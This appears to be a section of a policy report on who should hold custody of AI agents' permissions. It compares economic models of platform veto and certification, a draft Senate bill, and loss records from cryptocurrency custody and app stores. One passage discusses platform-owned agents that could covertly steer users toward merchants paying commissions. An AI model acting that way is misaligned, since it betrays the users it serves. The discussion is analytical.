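In the third regime, certified delegation, a public standard sets a maximum level of expected harm. A platform may not refuse an agent merely for being automated if it meets the standard, but keeps its veto over agents that don't. In Zhang and Xu's proposal, a platform could still suspend a certified agent on evidence of a specific fault, such as ignoring a revocation or exceeding a rate limit.

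| | Ideal | Platform control | User control | Certification, best standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 10.90 | 8.78 | 8.99 | 9.86 |
| Welfare lost against the ideal | – | 19.5% | 17.5% | 9.5% |

Welfare here is the value produced minus the harm and everyone's investment costs. The ideal is the highest welfare a planner could achieve by choosing all three investments. Zhang and Xu picked the parameters to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any market, so the percentages are not estimates of how much welfare real platforms destroy.

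Certification beats both user control and platform control only if the standard allows expected harm of between 0.022 and 0.047, about 17% of the range tested. The best standard is 0.0305. Any standard looser than 0.047 has no effect, because a provider under user control would meet it anyway. At 0.022, the provider has to invest about 2.9, nearly three times what it would choose under user control, and the extra cost cancels the benefit.

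A certifier could miss this range by being cautious. Zhang and Xu show that a certifier that measures harm imperfectly and wants to be confident that an agent passes effectively applies a stricter standard than the published one. For example, if its measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.005 and it wants 95% confidence, a published standard of 0.0305 becomes about 0.022 in practice, right at the edge of the range.

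### Where the gain comes from

Moving from platform control to certification recovers 10 percentage points of lost welfare. Only 2 of these come from removing the veto, which is the difference between platform control and user control and raises the provider's investment from 1.01 to 1.08. The other 8 come from the standard, which raises the provider's investment to 1.96.

The safety standard is surprisingly productive because the model uses one number for everything the provider invests, so a provider that nearly doubles its investment to pass a safety test also ends up with a much more capable agent. In reality, better audit logs don't help an agent find a cheaper flight. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their model can't separate investment in safety from investment in capability. Most of those 8 points might well disappear in a model that could.

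Reduced risk contributes very little. By their formula, expected harm falls from about 0.047 under user control to 0.0305 under certification, which is roughly 2% of the welfare gain. Two larger illustrations follow the same pattern. In a shopping example loosely based on the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, extra output is worth $3.73 billion a year and reduced risk $0.05 billion. In a social-network example based on the one between WeChat and Doubao, the figures are $1.32 billion and $0.05 billion. (The dollar amounts come from scaling the model to assumed values of $50 billion and $30 billion a year.)

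Harm is small by assumption in the baseline. Even an agent whose provider invested nothing would cause harm of only 0.15, or 1.4% of ideal welfare. The baseline therefore can't be used to determine whether platforms need a veto to keep people safe. Expected harm is slightly lower under user control than under platform control because the provider invests a little more.

Zhang and Xu also mapped when each of the two simpler regimes is better. They varied how much the agent's and the platform's investments matter to output, over a grid of 8,281 combinations. User control was better at 3,737 points and platform control at 3,166. They report these as about 54% and 46% of the grid, but the percentages are shares of the 6,903 points counted, and Zhang and Xu don't explain the other 1,378.

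In the map, unlike in the baseline, only 15% of the provider's investment is assumed to go towards security under user control, with no such neglect under platform control. The map also raises the starting level of harm from 0.15 to 0.50. At the baseline levels of investment, these two changes would put expected harm at about 0.38 under user control and 0.17 under platform control. The difference of 0.21 is as large as user control's entire lead in the baseline. Without the assumed neglect, user control comes out slightly ahead even in the social-network example, where the platform's contribution matters far more than the agent's. Platform control's 46% therefore seems to depend heavily on that assumption. A provider with guaranteed access may have less reason to worry about security, but somebody would have to measure the extent of any neglect.

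The reported welfare of 9.86 for certification also leaves out its cost. The theory includes fees and administrative costs, but the equations give 9.86 only if these are zero. Costs above 0.87, or 8% of ideal welfare, would reduce welfare under certification below that under user control.

Zhang and Xu concede that a provider wouldn't meet the best standard without help, and suggest subsidies or reduced liability. This looks like a smaller problem, because their equations imply that the provider would voluntarily meet a standard of about 0.033 if certification were free, and welfare at that standard is still about 9.8.

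The paper reports results for 14 variants of the model. The provider invested less under platform control than under user control in all 14, which follows from the model's assumptions. Certification beat both other regimes in 13. The map still divided into stable regions in 11 variants, and greater risk called for a stricter standard in 11. It is uncertain which variants were run, because the paper still contains a note to update the list to match the code "before submission".

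Some of the baseline figures are also inconsistent. The paper lists output of 12.39 for the ideal case, but subtracting the harm and the cost of the listed investments leaves about 6.5, not the listed welfare of 10.90. The welfare figures follow from the equations, so the percentages hold within the model, but the output figures and some of the investments appear wrong.

The most robust finding is that a veto discourages investment by those who depend on the platform. Determining how much it discourages them, and whether a safety standard is the right remedy, would require data from actual agent companies.

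### The certifier as a gatekeeper

The certifier in this model has no interests of its own and chooses the standard that is best for everyone. A certifier that favoured the platform could instead set the limit at 0.010. The provider would then have to invest 7, at a cost of 29.4, nearly three times the welfare in the ideal case. No provider would apply for certification, so the platform would regain its veto through what is nominally a safety rule.

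Zhang and Xu recognise this danger and compare three kinds of certifier. Platforms know their own systems best but could use the standard against competitors. Governments have less of a conflict of interest but may be too slow to keep up with agents. Zhang and Xu lean towards independent auditors under public oversight, with published standards and a right of appeal, at least where the platform competes with the agents it would certify.

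A draft US Senate bill resembles this proposal. Under the June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to admit agents that their users had authorised. Agent providers would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC could recognise independent certifiers, but not any that get most of their revenue from a single agent provider or platform. Platforms could turn away agents that were unregistered or that repeatedly facilitated fraud. They could also set privacy and security standards, but a platform that rejected an agent under those standards would have to report its reasons to the FTC, and the provider could appeal.

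Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it went to a Senate committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The firm notes that the bill has agents enter through a separate "door" and does not address agents that operate the user's own browser.

The draft also counts people who host agents for their own use as providers, so a traveller with an agent on a laptop would have to register with the FTC before using the new interface. The FTC could allow self-attestation, which might make registration easy. Certification would be harder because the traveller would have to pay for an audit alone, while a company with a million users could spread the cost over all of them. The draft wouldn't make certification compulsory, but if platforms came to expect it, a rule meant to protect users from platforms could push users towards agents hosted by large companies.

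It isn't clear that anyone can yet certify an agent's loyalty. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, argues that there is no reliable record of why an agent did something, and that an honest mistake about what a user wanted can be hard to distinguish from favouring the provider. She also doubts the registrar's independence, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president may fire the heads of agencies like the FTC. A certifier could still check simpler things, such as whether an agent stops when the user revokes its permission.

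### A right to leave

Another remedy for hold-up is to make it easier to leave the platform. In *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, Xie (2026) models a platform that hosts agents built by outside developers. Once the developers have invested, the platform can raise its fees or send their agents fewer tasks. Xie would still let the platform make changes, because some are sensible, such as removing an unsafe agent. But developers could move to another platform and take a verified record of the agent's work, its settings and any user-authorised memory.

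In Xie's illustrative numerical example, each developer invests (0.8 + 2p)/4, where p is the degree of portability, from 0 to 1. Investment is 0.20 if nothing is portable and 0.41 at the platform's preferred level, p = 0.42. A selfish platform gives up some of its hold over developers because it profits from what they then build. Society would benefit from still more portability in this example. However, Xie shows that a platform can also be too open if moving agents duplicates infrastructure or creates security risks and the platform doesn't bear the resulting losses.

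An exit right is of little use unless another platform accepts the record. Each platform may wait for the other to pay for compatible systems first, in which case neither pays. A traveller who has spent months teaching a hosted agent their preferences is in much the same position as these developers, although Xie doesn't model users. The traveller could leave at any time, but would have to start again if no other agent could use what the old one learned.

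### Agent advocates and platform agents

In Zhang and Xu's model, the user and the agent provider are on the same side. "User control" would stop an airline from refusing a dot, but OpenAI would still run the dot, enforce its limits and be able to shut it down. A user could therefore have a full delegation right but very little custody. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) is about this relationship between users and the companies that run their agents.

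They contrast platform agents with agent advocates. A platform agent serves the company that owns it, which is or hopes to become a dominant intermediary. The user controls an agent advocate, which acts only for the user and may run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. Most agents would fall somewhere between the two.

The argument starts from how platforms make money now. Targeted advertisements influence people only slightly, and most people ignore most of them. Through an agent that handles someone's mail, calendar and purchases, a company could learn as much about them as a close friend knows, and use it to steer them individually. In the flight example, a platform's agent might favour an airline that pays a commission, and a traveller who no longer compares fares would be unlikely to notice. The company could also build rules into the agent that prevent users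 from doing things the company disapproves of.

Kapoor and colleagues expected platform agents to come first because large platforms already have users and data, and have billions in AI investment to recoup. The ownership of Dots and Muse fits that prediction. The paper predates both products, so it can't be evidence that they put their makers' interests first.

To make advocates possible, they want capable open models, publicly funded computing power and rules that stop platforms from blocking agents. Open models matter because a company that sells a loyal agent could later change its strategy, but it can't withdraw a model from the user's own disk. They also propose credentials that identify agents, and "clearinghouses", independent servers that would secure transactions between agents and offer recourse when something goes wrong. But if every agent had to go through a clearinghouse to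 make a purchase, the clearinghouse could shut any of them out, just as a compulsory certifier could. This casts doubt on their claim that clearinghouses wouldn't turn into platforms because each would perform only one function.

They acknowledge serious objections. Researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that an agent is loyal, and an agent on the user's own laptop can misunderstand its instructions too. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. Many people may prefer a platform's agent because it is convenient and backed by a large security team.

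The most important objection for custody is that platforms also protect people who never hired the agent. Suppose the traveller asks an agent to read a group chat and find dates that suit everyone. One friend has written that she can't travel in May because of an operation. If the agent uses a hosted model, her message goes to a company she has never dealt with. A local model would keep the message on the traveller's machine, but the friend couldn't check that. Only the messaging service can refuse the agent access on her behalf. Zhang and Xu also want stricter standards where an agent handles other people's messages, even though they give this kind of harm almost no weight in their baseline numbers.

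*The Agentic Economy* (2025) describes other benefits of closed systems. A company that decides which agents may deal with each other can keep out fraudulent ones, and it could insure users against an agent's mistakes. But the same control would let a few companies extract large profits and limit competition. Kapoor and colleagues themselves accept that centralised control makes it easier to govern users, and that an economy of agent advocates would be freer but riskier.

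Kolt and Lazar took this further in a later paper with other co-authors, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from a strong presumption that users may delegate any access they already have, but accepts several grounds for refusing an agent, including fraud, server load, the privacy of third parties and the need for some spaces, such as support groups, to remain human. One of its examples is TomWikiAssist, an agent that began editing and creating Wikipedia pages in March 2026. Volunteers noticed it, the agent said it was an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban legitimate because large numbers of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who review changes.

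Pattison and colleagues reject refusals that protect a platform's competitive position or keep its users locked in. Under their test, a restriction must address a concrete risk that no milder measure could adequately address. The test is reasonable but hard for outsiders to apply, because the platform usually has the data on fraud and server load that would show whether its reason is genuine. The reports on refusals proposed in Warner's draft would help, since the FTC would publish them with sensitive business data removed.

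To protect the friend in the group chat, the messaging service must be able to refuse an agent, but no company needs to hold the traveller's credentials or run the agent. The need to protect third parties is therefore mostly an argument for letting services refuse agents for good reason, and users could still host their own agents. It supports custody by an agent provider mainly where the abuse is spread over many services. If someone uses an agent to harass a person by email, on social networks and through booking sites, each service sees only a few of the messages, while a company hosting the agent could see them all.

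## Loss and theft records from cryptocurrency custody

For more than fifteen years, cryptocurrency owners have either held their own keys or left them with a company, and both groups have lost a great deal. A private key is a very large secret number that a wallet program uses to sign transfers. The network moves coins for anyone who supplies a valid signature, because it has no other evidence of who owns them. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) explains that an owner who loses the key loses the coins. If a thief copies the key and transfers the coins, nobody can generally undo the transfer. An exchange such as Binance usually pools its customers' coins under its own keys and keeps a database of what it owes each customer. Customers log in with a password and rely on the exchange to return their coins. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) lists both confidentiality and availability among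 the aims of key storage. These aims conflict because every backup of a key protects against loss but gives thieves another copy to steal.

### Exchanges that lost their customers' coins

Companies can be as careless with keys as individuals. *Practical Aspects of the Bitcoin System* (2013) collects early cases. Bitomat had no backups and lost 17,000 bitcoin when the virtual machine that ran the exchange was deleted. Thieves who robbed Bitcoinica in May 2012 also took its master password. The company kept using the password and lost another 40,000 bitcoin in July. BitMarket.eu lost nearly 20,000 of its customers' bitcoin by speculating with them.

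Mt. Gox, then the largest exchange, agreed to take over Bitomat and compensate its customers. Mt. Gox went bankrupt in February 2014 with around 850,000 bitcoin missing, about 750,000 of which belonged to customers. It later found 200,000 of them in an old wallet. The trustee began returning coins only in July 2024 and had about 142,000 to distribute, roughly a fifth of what customers had deposited. But the price of a bitcoin had risen about a hundredfold since the bankruptcy, so a fifth of the coins was worth far more in dollars than the full deposits had been in 2014.

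FTX failed in November 2022. Its executives had let an affiliated trading firm use about $8 billion of customers' money, so better key security would not have prevented the loss. The bankruptcy plan valued claims at November 2022 prices, when a bitcoin cost about $17,000, and paid most customers somewhat more than that value. By the first payments in February 2025, a bitcoin cost more than $90,000. A customer with one bitcoin at FTX was repaid in full in dollars, but that money bought only about a fifth of a bitcoin. The share that an exchange repaid therefore depends on whether it is measured in dollars or coins.

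What customers can recover also depends on who owned the deposits. Celsius paid interest on coins that customers left in its Earn accounts. It froze withdrawals and then filed for bankruptcy in July 2022, with about $4.2 billion in those accounts, according to the law firm Bracewell (2023). If the customers still owned the coins, they could ask for them back, but if Celsius owned them, the customers were unsecured creditors, who share whatever remains after creditors with stronger claims are paid.

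Judge Martin Glenn ruled in January 2023 that Celsius owned the coins customers had deposited in its interest-bearing accounts. He applied "ordinary contract rules", according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. Customers had entered a binding contract by accepting the terms of use, which "unambiguously transfer title and ownership" of the coins to Celsius. Glenn rejected several states' argument that it was unclear whether customers understood this, according to Fox Rothschild (2023), but he did not extend his ruling to Celsius's Custody accounts, which paid no interest. He also left individual customers free to raise their own defences (Morrison Foerster, 2023).

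The ruling affected 600,000 account holders, according to PYMNTS's *Bankruptcy Judge*. By late 2024 they had recovered about 60% of the dollar value their claims had at the time of the bankruptcy. Until the freeze, they could see a balance and withdraw it, just as an owner could. Users of hosted agents may be in a similar position. The provider's terms may already settle who owns an agent's accumulated memories, and few users will have read those terms.

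Customers fared better after two record thefts, including Bybit's in February 2025. Fortune (2025) puts Bybit's loss at $1.4 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Within days, Bybit borrowed and bought enough cryptocurrency to cover what it owed its customers. Several Bybit employees had to approve the transfer, and they did so because the attackers had altered the web page on which they reviewed it. Some of the agent protocols also require people to approve each payment, but this protects them only if the screen shows the payment they are actually signing.

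On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.4 billion from Binance, the largest crypto theft so far. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) traces how the attacker submitted valid signed authorizations on Ethereum that let the attacker's own code run one of Binance's wallets, and then emptied it. Billions of dollars of the stolen funds were in stablecoins, tokens that track the dollar. Whoever has the key can spend them, but their issuers can freeze them. The attacker spent nearly 20 minutes swapping $325 million of the stablecoins for ether, which nobody can freeze. The first freezes came less than an hour after the theft began.

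Binance said within days that it had covered 90% of the losses (CNA, *Binance says it has covered 90% of losses from $6.3 billion hack*, 2026), but withdrawals were not due to resume until 1 November (The National, *Binance covers 90 per cent of assets stolen in $6.3 billion hack*, 2026). By early December it had reimbursed its users, but its emergency fund was half full, at about $500 million (Brooks, *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full*, 2026). Even a full fund would have covered only about a sixth of the $6.3 billion loss, so customers depended on the company's other money, and a smaller exchange might have gone bankrupt.

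Victims rarely get anything back from the thieves. The security company Blockaid examined 60 attacks in which thieves took $1.18 billion, and victims recovered 0.8% of it. The thieves moved the money on in a median of 17 minutes, according to Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies* (2026). Customers of a solvent exchange can seek compensation from it, but people who hold their own keys usually have nobody else to claim against.

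### Lost keys and emptied wallets

*Phoenix* (2021) cites a 2019 study that put permanent losses at 20% of all bitcoin mined, which is a common estimate. Estimates like this usually start from coins that haven't moved for many years and assume that some share of them no longer has an owner with a key. The blockchain records when coins moved but not whether anyone can still move them, so lost coins look the same as coins held by a patient investor. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed share, and on assumptions about the roughly one million coins that bitcoin's inventor probably mined and never spent.

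*Bitcoin Burn Addresses* (2025) found 3,197.61 bitcoin, or 0.016% of the supply, in 7,905 addresses for which almost certainly nobody has a key. This is a lower bound for one rare kind of loss and excludes forgotten keys. The two figures differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and blockchain data alone can't narrow the gap much.

*The Other Side of the Coin* (Krombholz, Judmayer and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 990 bitcoin users and found that about 22% had lost coins or keys at least once. Of these, 43% said it was their own fault, for example because they had formatted a hard drive. The respondents were early users who chose to take part, and people who had lost everything and given up on bitcoin were unlikely to answer. The survey is good evidence that people lose keys through ordinary accidents, but it is not a reliable measure of how often today's owners do.

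Theft from personal wallets is easier to observe, because the coins move. An analysis by Chainalysis, republished by Asia Times, counts 158,000 incidents and at least 80,000 victims in 2025, about twice as many victims as in 2022. Chainalysis thinks the increase is probably because more people own cryptocurrency. The thieves took $713 million, down from $1.5 billion in 2024, an average of at most about $9,000 per victim.

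These figures are lower bounds because forensic companies report only what they can establish with more than 99% accuracy, and therefore miss many crimes (Marrinan, 2026, *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*).

A few thieves threaten the owner instead of hacking a computer. They stole a record $58 million this way in 2025 and more than $30 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). Many recent attacks were in France, where a breach of tax records had made it easier to find owners. Someone who keeps a key at home can usually hand over everything at once, without the delay that an exchange can impose on a large withdrawal.

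### Token approvals and spending without a limit

Many owners lose coins while still holding their key, through a permission they gave to a program. These losses are the closest parallel in the record to AI agents.

Ethereum runs programs as well as recording transfers. A token on Ethereum is itself a program, with a table of who has how much. If an owner wants a trading application to swap some tokens, the owner first calls the token's `approve` function, naming the application and an amount, called the allowance. The application can then move tokens from the owner's account to any other account until it has used up the allowance. At any moment it can take

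```
available = min(allowance, balance)
```

Suppose a wallet contains 1,000 tokens and its owner wants to swap 50. The swap uses up an approval for 50. An unlimited approval lets the application take the other 950 after the swap. It remains in force even if the balance falls to zero, so the application can also take any future deposits of the token.

The owner can revoke an approval by setting the allowance to zero. Ruaro, Gritti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Approve Once, Regret Forever* that this works even if the application has stopped functioning, because the owner deals only with the token. So the owner can grant, limit and revoke approvals without any company's permission, but pays a network fee for each approval and revocation.

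Most owners made little use of these powers. In *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) examined the 25.4 million approvals on Ethereum up to July 2021 and found that 60% were unlimited. They then tested 22 applications and nine wallets. All 22 applications asked for an unlimited approval. Only five of the 31 interfaces let the user change the amount, and only three explained what an approval was. The researchers considered it good practice to approve an amount when needed and spend it promptly, and found that users did this in 2,475 of about 1.5 million cases, or 0.2%.

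This is probably the most useful finding for agents in the cryptocurrency record. The owners had nearly pure self-custody, but they accepted the default that the application's designers chose. The alternative meant paying another fee and clicking again every time. Wallets may well have improved since 2021, but an agent that asks for "Always allow" offers its user much the same trade-off.

An unlimited approval can lead to theft even if the owner chose an honest application. In December 2021, attackers altered the website of an application called Badger so that its users approved the attackers' addresses, and stole $120 million. Other attackers exploit a flaw in the application itself to make it request a transfer from a victim's account to their own. The token checks only that an approved application is making the request, so the transfer goes through. Ruaro and colleagues call this a confused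 deputy attack and estimate that such attacks have cost more than $65 million since 2020.

A tool built to find these flaws checked 424,676 programs that had at some point received an approval. It flagged 32,582 as potentially vulnerable and produced working attacks on 410, about 0.1% of the total. The confirmed flaws put about $3.4 million at risk. The 0.1% rate is fairly low, but these programs are much easier to test than an agent because their code is public and doesn't change, whereas nobody can list all the sentences that might mislead a language model.

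Phishing is more common. *Dissecting Payload-based Transaction Phishing on Ethereum* (2024) found that about 5% of 4.2 million approvals were phishing. A newer kind of approval, the permit, requires only the owner's signature and no fee. Of 13,877 permits in the same study, 46% were phishing. Few honest applications may have used permits at the time, which would inflate the share. Permits remove the fee that discourages owners from approving small amounts, but make it easier to sign something by mistake.

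Broad permissions seem to do the most damage. *SolPhishHunter* (2025) found that on the Solana network, scams that transferred control of a whole token account were the rarest type but caused 73.85% of the losses. *Revealing the Dark Side of Smart Accounts* studies EIP-7702, an Ethereum feature that lets an ordinary wallet run under a program's code. This is about as close as cryptocurrency comes to giving an agent a signed-in session. More than 63% of the transactions that authorised a program in this way were associated with attacks.

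Owners can revoke approvals after an attack becomes public, but many don't. In *Slow Cleanup, Fast Extraction*, Sheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed samples of approvals for 30 days after several incidents. They recorded when owners explicitly set their allowances to zero and when the developers closed the flaw for everyone.

| Application | Approvals in force beforehand | Revoked within 30 days | When developers closed the flaw |
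|---|---|---|---|
| Socket | 37 | 9 | Within minutes of disclosure |
| LiFi | 81 | 2 | Within minutes of disclosure |
| Maestro | 45 | 0 | Before disclosure |
| Dolomite | 85 | 1 | Before disclosure |
| Unibot | 44 | 44 | Not verified |
| Sushi | 5 | 3 | Time unknown |
| Multichain | 19 | 8 | Not verified |

In the first four cases, owners revoked only 12 of 248 approvals. This may have been sensible, since the developers had closed the flaw and many people presumably wanted to keep using the application. But the fix protects users only against that flaw, and the application's other functions can still use the old approvals.

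The Multichain approvals are more worrying because 11 of the 19 were still in force after a month, and Sheng and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had closed the old program. More than 13 days after disclosure, 1.4 wrapped ether (a token that stands for ether) arrived in one account, and the program used the old approval to move it out in the same block (a batch of transactions that the network processes together). The purpose of the transfer is unknown.

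All the approvals at Unibot, a trading bot that people use through the messaging app Telegram, were revoked within 21 hours. The company may have revoked them itself, since it presumably needs its users' keys to trade for them. Even so, half of the revocations took more than five and a half hours. In the meantime, one owner twice bought back tokens after a theft and lost them again, once after 60 seconds and once after 84.

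Central control can help recover stolen funds. In September 2025, attackers tricked a user of Venus, a lending application, into making them delegates over a $13 million account. According to an analysis in Asia Times, a monitoring service raised an alarm, and Venus paused the whole application within 20 minutes and recovered all the money within 12 hours. This account comes from Chainalysis, which owns the monitoring service and has a commercial interest in reporting a success. The pause also locked out every other user for several hours. Still, the victim couldn't have recovered the money alone, because the attackers were using a permission the victim had given them.

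An agent provider that can pause all its agents has the same advantage against a fast attack. A user who hosts an agent would want a limit that holds while they are asleep. A token allowance for the exact amount needed provides this because the token's contract enforces it, but most services an agent uses have no equivalent.

### Why the two loss rates are hard to compare

One way to compare the safety of cryptocurrency at an exchange and in its owner's wallet is to divide the amount lost in a year by the amount held. Thieves took $713 million from personal wallets in 2025, which is a rough lower bound on the amount lost. The amount held in personal wallets isn't known, because one person can have twenty wallets and an exchange can keep a million customers' coins in one. The theft rate would be about 0.14% if people held $500 billion in their own wallets, and about 0.05% if they held $1.5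 trillion. These rates exclude coins that became inaccessible because their owners lost the keys.

For exchanges, the comparison with personal wallets depends on the dates chosen. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) counts 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, mainly of companies and financial applications, with total losses of $972 million. The median loss was about $219,000 and the mean $4.7 million. The Binance theft four months later was more than six times as large as all 207 combined, so a comparison of custodians with personal wallets made on 28 October would have given a very different result from one made two days later.

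The two groups of owners also differ. People who hold their own keys may know more about security than the average exchange customer, hold coins for longer, or have more to steal. Chainalysis found different theft rates among personal wallets on networks with similar technology, which it attributes partly to who uses the networks and which applications are popular there. If theft rates vary this much among personal wallets, a gap between personal wallets and exchanges could easily come from differences between their users rather than from who holds the key.

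Customers don't always lose money when an exchange is robbed. Binance and Bybit customers got their money back after thefts, whereas Celsius customers lost a good part of theirs without any theft. A fair comparison of platform custody and self-custody would set customers' unrecovered losses, including those from frozen accounts and insolvency, against losses from theft and lost keys among people who hold their own keys. Nobody appears to have the data for this.

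In these records, custodians fail rarely, but when they do, many people lose access at once, and whether they are repaid depends on how much money the company has left. Owners of personal wallets suffer many smaller, mostly unconnected losses and bear them alone. TRM Labs found a similar pattern among hacks, with compromised keys and infrastructure accounting for about 15% of incidents but 76% of the money stolen. The pattern would probably carry over to AI agents, because a thief who breaks into a provider gets access to many users' sessions.

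### When everyone has to change keys

Keys can also become unsafe without anyone losing them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly reported that researchers at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies didn't name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer post-quantum standards, whose algorithms the US standards agency NIST selected to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

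It is therefore unknown whether bitcoin's signatures are among the weak ones. If they were, an attacker could eventually work out private keys from public information, and every owner would have to move their coins to a new kind of address. An exchange could do this for all its customers, who might not notice. People who hold their own keys would each have to hear about the problem, install new software, find the old key and send a transaction, and those who have died or lost their keys would never do so.

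Bitcoin's users have already discussed what to do with the coins left behind, because a large enough quantum computer would create the same problem. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes three options. If the network changes nothing, attackers take the coins. If it "burns" them, nobody can spend coins that weren't moved by a deadline, even if their owner is still alive. The third option, Hourglass, would limit how quickly anyone can spend old coins.

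Bitcoin has never been through a forced migration, so there is no record of how many owners would migrate too late. The Multichain case suggests that many might, since fewer than half of the sampled approvals were revoked within a month even though money was at risk. Relying on an exchange is also risky, because an exchange that migrates too late exposes all its customers at once.

The same change would be much less dangerous for someone who hosts their own agent. If the key a traveller uses to sign payment mandates were no longer safe, the airline could stop accepting it, ask the traveller to sign in some other way, and register a new key. A traveller who missed the deadline would be unable to use the agent for a while but would keep the account and the bookings.

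Cryptocurrency exaggerates the danger of holding one's own keys, mainly because a service such as an airline can restore a customer's access. A bitcoin owner can be identified only by the key, so losing it means losing the coins unless the owner kept a backup or used a wallet that lets chosen guardians restore access. An airline can also identify a traveller by name, email address and past bookings. If the traveller loses the laptop holding all the agent's tokens, the airline can cancel them and issue new ones. Even if a fifth of all bitcoin is lost, there is no reason to expect a fifth of people with self-hosted agents to lose their accounts. Cryptocurrency is a better guide to actions an agent has already taken with its permission, because some of them can't be undone, such as sending a passport number to a stranger.

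## Malware measurements and removal records from app stores

A bitcoin owner can install any wallet program and pay anyone without any company's approval. The maker of a phone's operating system can review most apps before release, withhold the signature that the phone checks before running them, and remove them afterwards.

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 9.1 million submissions for review, counting repeat attempts. Apple rejected 2.1 million of them, or 23%. Much of app review is ordinary quality control. About 65% of the rejected submissions broke performance rules, which cover problems such as crashes and unfinished features, and 7% broke safety rules. One submission can break several rules, and some harms, such as privacy violations, fall under the legal rules instead of the safety rules.

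Unlike Android phones, iPhones run an app only if its signature traces back to a certificate from Apple, so Apple can stop even apps that never went through its store. In January 2019, Apple revoked a certificate that Facebook was supposed to use only for employees' apps but had also used to give outsiders an app that collected their data. Facebook's internal apps stopped working on employees' iPhones until Apple restored the certificate.

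An Android developer can usually create a signing key without anyone's approval. The signature shows that an update comes from whoever signed the previous version, but not who that is. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, found that about 1.8 million phones had apps signed with sample keys from Android's public source code, which anyone can use. Some of these apps used the package names of WhatsApp and Minecraft.

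When a store removes an app, copies already installed on phones usually keep working. The operating system's maker can also delete installed copies remotely, as Google did in March 2011 with a family of malicious apps called DroidDream.

### Harmful apps by source

Kotzias and colleagues used records from June to September 2019 covering 12.2 million Android phones. The phones belonged to customers of NortonLifeLock, a security company where two of the three researchers worked. They counted an app as unwanted if at least four antivirus programs flagged it, and found that 18.3% of the phones encountered at least one such app. Stricter and looser thresholds gave figures between 10% and 24%.

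This probably understates how many phones had unwanted apps, because the researchers had antivirus reports for only 13% of the app files and treated the rest as harmless. Most of the unwanted apps weren't stealing money, and 17 of the 20 most common families were "potentially unwanted programs", mainly aggressive advertising. The researchers identified banking trojans, which steal bank logins, on about 30,000 phones, or 0.25%, though antivirus programs may have given other banking trojans only a generic label.

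They then traced where apps came from, using 412.6 million installations for which they could identify the installing program. The last column below is calculated from their two columns of shares.

| Source | Share of all installations | Share of unwanted installations | Unwanted share of distinct app files | Risk per installation, Google Play = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% | 1 |
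| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% | 2.4 |
| Backups and phone transfers | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 3.1 |
| Manual installation of a file | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% | about 19 |
| Phone makers' and carriers' own software | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% | about 19 |
| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% | – |

Google Play was the largest source of unwanted apps and also one of the safest places to get an app. If 100 of every 10,000 installations were unwanted, Play would account for 8,720 installations and about 68 of the unwanted ones, a rate of 0.8%. Other stores would account for 570 installations and about 10 unwanted ones, a rate of 1.8%. Play has more unwanted installations because it has about fifteen times as many installations overall. Even if most Android malware comes from Play, that alone is not a reason to get apps elsewhere.

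The paper describes other stores as five times riskier than Play, but that figure compares distinct files, so an app with ten users counts as much as one with ten million. Per installation, they are 2.4 times riskier, presumably because many of their bad files had few users. Software from phone makers and carriers showed the opposite pattern. Only 1.2% of the files it installed were unwanted, but those files ended up on a great many phones.

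The unwanted share also varied widely among other stores. It was 0.7% at Amazon's store and 0.9% at the phone maker Vivo's, close to Play's, but 11.7% at Huawei's and 10.5% at the Iranian store Bazaar. A careful operator can evidently run a fairly clean store without making the operating system. Some of the riskiest installers belonged to companies with the most control over the phone. Installers with system-level privileges, which ordinary users couldn't uninstall, accounted for 9% of unwanted installations.

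None of this measures how much Google's review reduced harm. People who install files by hand may want apps that Play forbids, and some know what they are installing. The sample also had few phones in China, where people rely on other stores because Play is restricted.

The newest figures come from Google and don't allow the same calculation. Google (2026) reports that in 2025 it blocked more than 1.75 million policy-violating apps from Play and banned over 80,000 developer accounts. The year before, it blocked 2.36 million apps. Neither app figure includes the bad apps that got through, so the drop could mean that fewer people tried to publish bad apps or that Google caught fewer of them.

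Google's Play Protect, the scanner built into most Android phones, identified more than 27 million new malicious apps outside Play in 2025. This figure can't be used with the 1.75 million figure to compare risk, because the first covers only malicious apps and the second covers every kind of policy violation. Google also didn't say how many installations either number relates to. When it announced stricter rules for outside apps in August 2025, Google said it had found over 50 times more malware from internet sources than on Play. It didn't explain how it calculated that ratio, which is far higher than those in the 2019 data.

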